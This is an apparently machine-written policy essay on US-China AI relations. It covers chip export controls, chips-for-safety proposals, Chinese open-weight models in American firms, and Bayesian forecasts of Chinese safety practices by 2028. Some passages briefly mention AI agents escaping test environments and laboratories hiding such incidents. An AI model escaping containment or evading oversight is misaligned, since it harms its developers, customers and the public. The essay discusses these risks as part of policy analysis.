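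Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* makes the related argument that controls can make American companies lose their dominance of the world market, and that poorly designed ones have often backfired. As the title suggests, the argument depends on timing. If very powerful AI is still far off, market share may be worth more than a temporary lead in computing power.

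Opponents think a rival gains more from the chips than Washington gains from the influence. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said of the H200 decision, "We are literally handing away our advantage." Anthropic's objection is more directly about safety. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* summarizes a May 2026 memo in which the company predicted that if Chinese models caught up, developers in both countries would rush their releases, and both governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

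Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls it recommends would also help its business. But its reasoning fits the race model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which a hostile rival is most dangerous when it is close behind. Under that model, controls make sense only if they can keep the gap wide.

### What Washington asked for in return

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and other American chipmakers sell advanced chips to China in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from a Washington think tank that opposed the decision, calls this a "pay-to-play scheme". The details followed on 15 January in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a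 licence for chips as powerful as the H200. Now they would decide case by case, provided that:

- American customers would not have to wait for the same chips, and shipments to China and Macau would come to no more than half of those within the United States;
- existing bans on military and blacklisted users did not cover the sale;
- the buyer would screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely;
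- an independent American laboratory had tested samples to confirm how powerful the chips were.

These conditions protect American supply and military security. None requires a buyer to test the models it trains, publish a safety framework or report an accident, though Washington can evidently attach detailed conditions to a sale when it wants to. The laboratory test is probably the most reliable of the four conditions, because it takes place in the United States before the chips leave.

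Sales started slowly. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, testified in the spring that no buyer had completed a purchase and that China's own policy was an obstacle, according to a column in The Washington Times. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that by 18 November it had stopped shipping them, despite American approval.

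Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips weakens the case that they give Washington influence. FDD cited reports that the Chinese authorities would limit purchases of the chips and exclude them from domestic subsidies. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200. Chinese companies want to buy American chips more than their government wants to let them, but any deal would need the government's agreement. Beijing might offer more for newer chips, which Washington has not agreed to sell.

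Since 19 November, Washington has also required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 570 chips at the performance limit in the January rule. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sent there end up in China.

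A safety condition would be easier to enforce on rented computing than on exported chips, because the provider can cut off a customer at any time. A data centre's licence could in principle require its Chinese customers to test their models. However, the Commerce Department said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

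### Chips for safety

Some writers propose a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its chip export controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in an interview with The Wire China that the controls have failed. He thinks the two countries should make a safety agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, and that Washington should be willing to give up the controls to get it.

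Others oppose the trade for different reasons. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says that Washington should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024, and talk to Beijing only about extreme risks. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, would pair talks with tighter controls because he thinks Beijing sees talks as a chance to extract concessions. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review objects to any package deal on the grounds that threats to human survival should not become bargaining chips.

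If nobody can check whether a developer is meeting a condition, the developer is likely to promise to meet it without doing so. In the earlier model of two developers, skipping the tests gained a faker 3, so with a reward of 5 inspectors had to catch 60 per cent of fakers to deter faking. Chips may be a bigger reward. If they were worth 20, catching 15 per cent would be enough, because a faker would be risking 20 to gain 3. But a faker who is caught loses only the chips that have not yet arrived. Once three quarters of them have arrived, only 5 is still at stake, and inspectors have to catch 60 per cent again.

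The order of exchange matters for the same reason, as it did when Latvia, unlike Romania, had to change its law before joining the Council of Europe. Washington could copy the Latvian case by releasing each batch of chips only after a developer had shown its test results. But unlike membership of an organization, chips help the buyer build more capable models, so the reward adds to the danger that the tests should control.

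Inspectors can more easily check how much computing power a developer uses than how honestly it tests its models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and enforce the cap by tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them. According to the paper, the proposal would be technically sufficient today, but advances in AI would make it less effective.

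Open weights offer another kind of check, because anyone can download a published model and test it. The American standards institute, NIST, found that a Zhipu model was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model. Washington could therefore make chip sales depend on what a company's published models can do rather than on what the company says about its tests. But inspectors would find a breach only after the release, when nobody can recall the weights, although Washington could still refuse the next shipment. A developer could also escape inspection by keeping its best model private.

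### Chinese models in American companies

Models also flow from China to the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American ones.

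Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

California could raise German standards because Californians bought German cars. A company that downloads a free model has no such influence over the developer, because it pays nothing, has no contract and cannot threaten to buy elsewhere. The developer may not know that the company uses its model. So the standards that spread with the model are mostly the developer's. An American user gets whatever the developer trained into it, which may include ways of answering that Chinese content rules encourage, and does not benefit from any test the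 developer skipped. Users can test and retrain the model themselves, but they can also make it less safe. The committees warn that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

American customers may gain more influence as Chinese developers start to charge. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a customer with a contract can ask for test results. But the committees treat the new terms as the start of a costly dependence.

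American lawmakers are trying to replace Chinese models rather than improve them. The committee chairs compare them to telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove, and recommend building American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Chinese developers have no reason to meet American safety standards if American customers reject their models for being Chinese, but they would if the United States excluded any model, American or Chinese, that failed a published test.

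Each government suspects the other of using exports to create dependence, with some reason. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe Beijing's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is similar to what Kessler hopes to achieve with chips. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips, and American lawmakers want to discourage the use of Chinese models. If each side becomes less dependent on the other, both governments will have less leverage.

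### Selling models in Europe

The European Union applies the same rules to American and Chinese models, so trade with it is a more promising way to spread a safety norm. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, even when the weights are public.

But a developer can also leave Europe out. In 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released its Hunyuan-Large model under a licence that does not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Excluding a region in a licence takes little effort, though a company with more European customers to lose might decide differently.

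The clearest sign that the AI Act had changed Chinese practice would be a Chinese company doing something that European law requires and Chinese law does not. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are missing from METR's list of safety frameworks, but this is only weak evidence that the Act has not changed what Chinese companies do. A company may give documents to European regulators without publishing them, and other Chinese companies may have acted differently.

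### Joint research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers and kept that position afterward, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. The counts leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they end around the time Washington first restricted chip sales, in October 2022, and describe collaboration before the rivalry intensified.

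Researchers have also moved between the two countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 47 per cent of leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, while 28 per cent worked there. On those figures, at least two in five of the researchers who had studied in China were working outside it.

Companies have also trained researchers abroad. In 1998 Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia, under Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded 01.AI. In 2015 a team there devised deep residual networks, a widely used design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Skills spread through the laboratory in both directions, but that does not show that safety norms did.

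Counts of papers and people measure how much contact there is, but not whether contact changes the subjects researchers choose or how seriously they take AI's risks. Testing that would require surveying the same researchers before and after they worked with foreign colleagues, and comparing them with similar researchers who did not. A single survey of Chinese and Western researchers would not be enough, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to look for foreign co-authors.

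Chinese research on AI safety grew even while the two governments were holding no formal talks on AI, according to Concordia AI's counts of papers. Researchers in both countries were also reaching similar results. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's findings on extreme risks resembled his own company's. When a rival's own laboratory finds the same danger, its government has less reason to suspect that foreigners invented it to slow the country down.

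### Safety work that rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. It later refused to share the technology with China. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing an accidental detonation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons.

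They look for AI safety research that could be as safe to share. For each subject, they consider whether sharing might advance harmful capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do damage. They conclude that ways of verifying claims about AI systems and shared protocols for safety work may suit cooperation particularly well. Singer draws similar lines for official talks. The table combines their examples.

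| Subject | Main danger in sharing it | Suitable for rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Low | Yes |
| Shared protocols | Low | Yes |
| How to organize teams that attack a model to find its flaws | Low, if the advice is general | Yes |
| Prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data | They could help attackers | No |
| Expert knowledge behind tests for biological weapons | It could help someone to build the weapons | No |
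| Training models on human feedback | It makes them more capable as well as safer | Doubtful |
| Software that both sides build together | One side could hide a back door in it | Doubtful |

A chips-for-safety deal also lacks a means of verification. If American and Chinese researchers developed verification methods together, neither government would have to trust a tool made by the other. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped their governments reach arms control agreements.

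Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation, but did not study how much good each kind would do or whether any developer has behaved differently because of it. Political risk is also hard to capture by comparing research subjects. The exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories dealt largely with verification and the protection of nuclear materials, subjects that would have done well by Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, but it still collapsed after the Cox Report.

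### Accusations of copying

AI has its own dispute over theft, centred on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The House committees say federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Beijing rejected a similar accusation from American agencies in September.

Paul Triolo, the consultant who expected little from the official talks, warned in May that publicly attributing Chinese progress to illicit copying would make technical talks on safety harder. Advocates of tighter controls reply that the copying is real and that Washington cannot ignore it for the sake of good relations. Both may be right, since publicly accusing China of copying could end useful work even if the accusation is true.

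Copying may also weaken safety more directly. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs gains some of the rival's abilities without doing the safety research that accompanied them. Its model may learn to refuse some dangerous requests, but the developer has not learned how to test whether the refusals work.

American companies that fear copying have reason to tell Chinese developers less about how their models work, including how they fail. Singer thinks Washington should plan any talks on testing jointly with American developers, who know best what would give away their secrets. The developers also have a commercial interest in keeping the list of permitted subjects short, so the government would need its own experts to judge which secrets matter.

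## What forecast the evidence supports

American developers have reasons to share less with Chinese developers, while both governments have reasons to keep talking. Nobody can be sure which reasons will matter more over the next few years, so a forecast has to say how likely each outcome is. China's failure to liberalize is strong evidence about some of these outcomes and almost none about others.

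### How far ahead experts can see

Most tests of political forecasting cover a few years at most. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts of up to 25 years from the project behind *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Some participants had studied the subject professionally, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

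The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column uses the share of cases that actually changed as the forecast for every country, though nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Forecast | Always "no change" | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
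| Border changes, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists forecast better than the generalists. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear and 9 per cent to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. The border specialists did no better than the generalists.

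Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a handful of questions may be enough to predict proliferation: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, whether an alliance or treaty could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. There is no similar list for predicting changes to borders, perhaps because political scientists understand secession less well than engineers understand bombs.

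The end of one-party rule seems more like a border change, since it can follow decades of stability and depends on events few people foresee. Whether a company adopts a safety practice looks more like the nuclear question, because it depends on a few things outsiders can estimate, such as the cost of the practice and the value of a lead over competitors. This is only an analogy, since the study covered neither subject.

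The study is also small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The researchers deliberately chose events that change slowly and have known causes. One surprise could have reversed some of the results. For example, the specialists thought a nuclear war less likely than the generalists did, so a war between 1997 and 2007 would have given them the worse score on that question.

Participants also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If an event has the same chance *f* every year, its chance over *T* years is

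1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A constant 1 per cent chance each year comes to 22 per cent over 25 years. Most people who gave an event at least a 10 per cent chance in the first five years gave it a lower chance in later periods than a constant annual chance would imply.

Rowen's forecast of a freer China scored worse than a coin toss, but one failure does not show that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that writers who think it feasible list a few forecasts that came true, while doubters list a few that failed badly. Rowen's would fit easily on the doubters' list.

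### Updating on China's record

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change a belief. It updates the prior, which is the probability of a claim before seeing the evidence, by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The updated probability is the posterior. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

Take the strong claim that engagement liberalizes large autocracies within a generation, and give it a prior of 30 per cent. China grew rich, traded heavily with democracies and remained Not Free. Suppose this path had a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true, since a good rule can have exceptions, and 0.9 if it is false. The posterior is

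(0.30 × 0.2) / (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 0.09

So the probability that the claim is true drops from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the claim is true in 300, and China stays authoritarian in 60 of those. The claim is false in the other 700, and China stays authoritarian in 630 of those. That makes 690 worlds that match what happened, and the claim is true in only 60 of them.

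The 0.9 may be too high. Przeworski and Limongi's dictatorships became democracies at an average rate of 2.1 per cent a year, and at that rate 59 per cent would survive for 25 years. Replacing 0.9 with 0.59 raises the posterior only to 13 per cent. The other two numbers matter more:

| Prior | China's path has probability 0.2 if the claim is true | China's path has probability 0.5 if the claim is true |
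|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 19% |
| 60% | 25% | 45% |

Someone who began as an enthusiast and expected many exceptions could still give the claim a 45 per cent probability. But a rule that fails half the time for large autocracies is not much help to a government dealing with one.

A different claim is that rivals adopt technical safety practices that benefit them. If this claim has a prior of 70 per cent, and the probability of China's failure to democratize is 0.80 when the claim is true and 0.85 when it is false, the posterior is 0.56 / 0.815, or 69 per cent. The estimate barely changes because a ruling party that refuses to hold free elections has as much reason as any other government to prevent plane crashes. China's failure to democratize is therefore a poor argument that Chinese developers will never test their models.

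China's air safety record is better evidence. If that record were twice as likely when the second claim is true as when it is false, it would raise confidence in the claim from 70 to 82 per cent. But scholars chose to study this case because it was striking. Allowing for that might reduce the ratio from 2 to 1.2, which would raise confidence to only 74 per cent.

### Why many failed forecasts count as about one

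Rowen missed three dates, and several American presidents also expected a freer China. Updating once for each failure would probably overstate the evidence. With the numbers used above, five updates in a row would cut the probability of the strong claim from 30 per cent to about 0.02 per cent.

The five failed forecasts count as one piece of evidence because they were all about China. Anyone who knows that China is still rated Not Free already knows that all five failed, so the other four failures add no evidence about whether the claim is true. The number of people who made the prediction shows how popular the idea was, but not how often engagement works.

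The count is slightly more than one, because each further year without change adds a little evidence. Another country would add more than another year does. Vietnam is also communist-ruled, has traded heavily with democracies, and has not liberalized its politics. If that path were half as likely with the claim true as with it false, the claim's probability would fall from 9 per cent to a little under 5. That overstates what Vietnam adds, because its leaders could learn from how the Chinese party kept power. The world has few large autocracies, so this kind of evidence will probably accumulate slowly.

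### Aviation or arms race

A forecaster also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that AI resembles, and the choice can greatly change the forecast. Five of the 42 nuclear questions that Tetlock asked over the two rounds ended in a new declared nuclear power within 25 years, a base rate of 12 per cent. He left out countries that nobody expected to build a bomb, such as Iceland and Fiji. If he had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 countries in each round, the base rate would have been close to 1 per cent.

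Some people class AI with political liberalization or military rivalry. Their best argument is that both governments already treat it that way. Washington restricts chips and has suspended an American model on national security grounds, and China's state security minister has described American models as a danger to his country's infrastructure. Each side thinks it would gain from being ahead, and much AI safety work happens in buildings that the other side's inspectors cannot enter. The exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories collapsed under similar conditions. People who hold this view also doubt that joint research will bring the two sides together, since advocates of engagement once expected the same of trade and study abroad.

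Others group AI with aviation and civilian nuclear safety because the safety practices require very little of the adopter politically. DeepSeek could test every model for dangerous capabilities without anyone in Beijing giving up power. An AI agent that escapes its test environment is likely to hurt its developer and the developer's customers first, much as a crash caused by poor maintenance kills the airline's own passengers. Chinese officials already warn about losing control of AI, and a Chinese laboratory has found dangers much like those that American developers report.

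Each side has a good case for some practices and a poor one for others, because AI safety covers several activities with different incentives.

| Practice | Who benefits | What the adopter gives up | Can outsiders check? | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI agents reliable | The developer and its customers | Little | Yes, by using them | Air safety |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | The public, and partly the developer | Time, and perhaps a lead | Partly, if the weights are open | Civilian nuclear security |
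| Reporting a model's escape inside a laboratory | Mostly other developers | Secrets and reputation | Hardly | Nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Capping the size of training runs | Both countries, if both comply | The chance to get ahead | Partly, by tracking chips | Missile defence treaty |

Adoption of the first two practices depends mostly on how much of an accident's harm would fall on the developer that caused it, and how much that developer would lose by being slower. These are the benefit and the lost lead in the adoption model. More capable AI raises both, since accidents become worse and a lead becomes more valuable. If developers' fear of their own accidents grows faster than the value they place on a lead, AI will become more like aviation. A visible accident could have that effect, whereas decisive use of AI in a war would probably make the lead seem more important.

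Self-interest alone is unlikely to be enough for the last two practices, so the ability to check compliance matters more. Chip tracking might help verify very large training runs, as satellites helped verify the missile treaty, but nothing comparable exists for detecting an incident that a laboratory decides to hide.

### Four forecasts for the end of 2028

Present conditions are a reasonable guide to a date about two years away, though AI changes fast enough to upset even a short forecast. In the table, the five Chinese developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The ranges are judgements about whether each outcome will happen, not whether engagement will cause it.

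| Outcome | What has to happen by 31 December 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | At least two of the five publish a document that names severe risks, sets thresholds and commits the company to act when a model crosses one | 50–75% |
| Incident alerts | Both governments confirm that one of them used the new channel to warn the other of a real AI incident | 15–35% |
| Verified limits | An agreement in force limits frontier AI development in both countries, and each side can check the other | 3–8% |
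| Changed values | At least one of the five keeps up a costly safety practice for six months after the outside rewards and rules behind it have gone | 1–5% |

### Published frameworks

A safety framework takes little effort to write and would help a Chinese company satisfy European regulators and foreign customers. TC260's national framework already provides official Chinese wording on severe risks, so a company could publish its own framework without seeming to follow an American lead. Moonshot has stated a limit on the hacking ability of the models it publishes, which is a step towards a threshold.

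The main reason for doubt is that Zhipu promised a framework in May 2024 and had not published one two years later. Chinese law also does not require one. The top of the range is therefore 75 per cent, even though a framework takes little effort to produce.

These companies are more likely to produce a document than to do real testing, as was the case with labour rights. There is perhaps a 20 to 40 per cent chance that two of them will routinely publish dangerous-capability test results when they launch their leading models.

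The forecast for frameworks should rise to about 90 per cent if China adopts a binding standard that requires thresholds, and fall to about 30 per cent if none of the five has published a framework by the end of 2027.

### Incident alerts

The two governments have agreed to set up a channel. Suppose there is a 65 per cent chance that it has staff and working procedures by 2028. If it does, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that one government uses it for a real incident, and then a 60 per cent chance that both confirm this in public. Together, these give a 23 per cent chance that all three happen. The channel could work better than this forecast suggests, because both governments may prefer to keep an embarrassing warning quiet.

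The missed calls of 1999 and 2023 are a reason to doubt that either side would answer in a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Routine messages about minor faults would be good evidence that such a habit was forming.

Trade is the most immediate risk to the dialogue. AsiaOne reports that the future of the tariff truce appears to depend on the meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments also name contacts there and hold a trial exchange soon afterwards, the forecast should rise to about 40 per cent. If either government suspends the dialogue over trade or Taiwan, the forecast should fall below 10 per cent.

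### Verified limits

In June 2026, users of Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. An agreement that each side could verify must be less likely still.

Small differences in wording seem to matter a lot in such forecasts. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In July 2025 the forecast was 19 per cent by 2030, 30 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2040, almost the same as nine months earlier. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether the two countries will have signed one, and in December 2024 its forecast was 35 per cent by 2030 and 70 per cent by 2040. Signing is easier than becoming a party, since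 China and the United States have both signed the nuclear test ban treaty and neither has ratified it, but that probably explains only some of the gap between the forecasts.

In March 2026, Manifold's market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* stood at 23 per cent for governments halting the most advanced AI work, with serious enforcement, by the end of 2033. The 9 per cent chance of some agreement to limit development between June 2026 and the end of 2028 is equivalent to about 3.7 per cent a year, which would reach 25 per cent by the end of 2033 if that rate held. The two forecasts are close, but the chance of an enforced halt should be lower because a halt is much harder to achieve than some agreement to limit development. Manifold's figure is probably less reliable because its market was small.

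A forecaster on Mantic made a similar distinction about the official talks. The forecaster thought a joint document endorsed by senior officials was materially more likely to contain vague language on safety than a shared technical benchmark.

The political obstacles are large. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the next day that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A limit on development would put that lead at risk. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that even the much narrower understanding on military decisions had no published mechanism nine days after the summit.

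A forecast range starting at zero would be overconfident, because rivals can change course, as the Soviet Union did on missile defence. But that change took five years and relied on satellites both countries already had.

If the two governments appointed technical teams to work out how to verify limits on computing power, the forecast should rise to between 15 and 20 per cent. A disaster that both governments blamed on AI could raise it further. Proof that either country was hiding a large military AI project would lower both this forecast and the one for incident alerts. Because a breakdown in relations would prevent both outcomes, anyone who scores these forecasts in 2029 should not treat them as independent tests.

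### Changed values

AI companies may well change their beliefs about the danger of AI by 2028, as Chinese nuclear specialists changed theirs about terrorism. Changing a company's values is harder, and we can see whether they have changed only when the incentives end.

Suppose there is a one in five chance that the rewards and rules behind some costly practice disappear in time at any of the five companies, and a 15 per cent chance that the company then keeps the practice anyway. The chance of both is 3 per cent. Most of the doubt is about whether anyone will be able to observe a change, so a low figure is only weak evidence that no one at these companies cares about safety for its own sake. The chance is lower still for the Communist Party's leaders, since even the strong claim about liberalization, at 9 per cent, allowed a generation for change.

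The most practical test is whether Moonshot still removes hacking material from its training data after the pressure from Beijing and Washington has faded. If it does, the forecast should rise well above 5 per cent.
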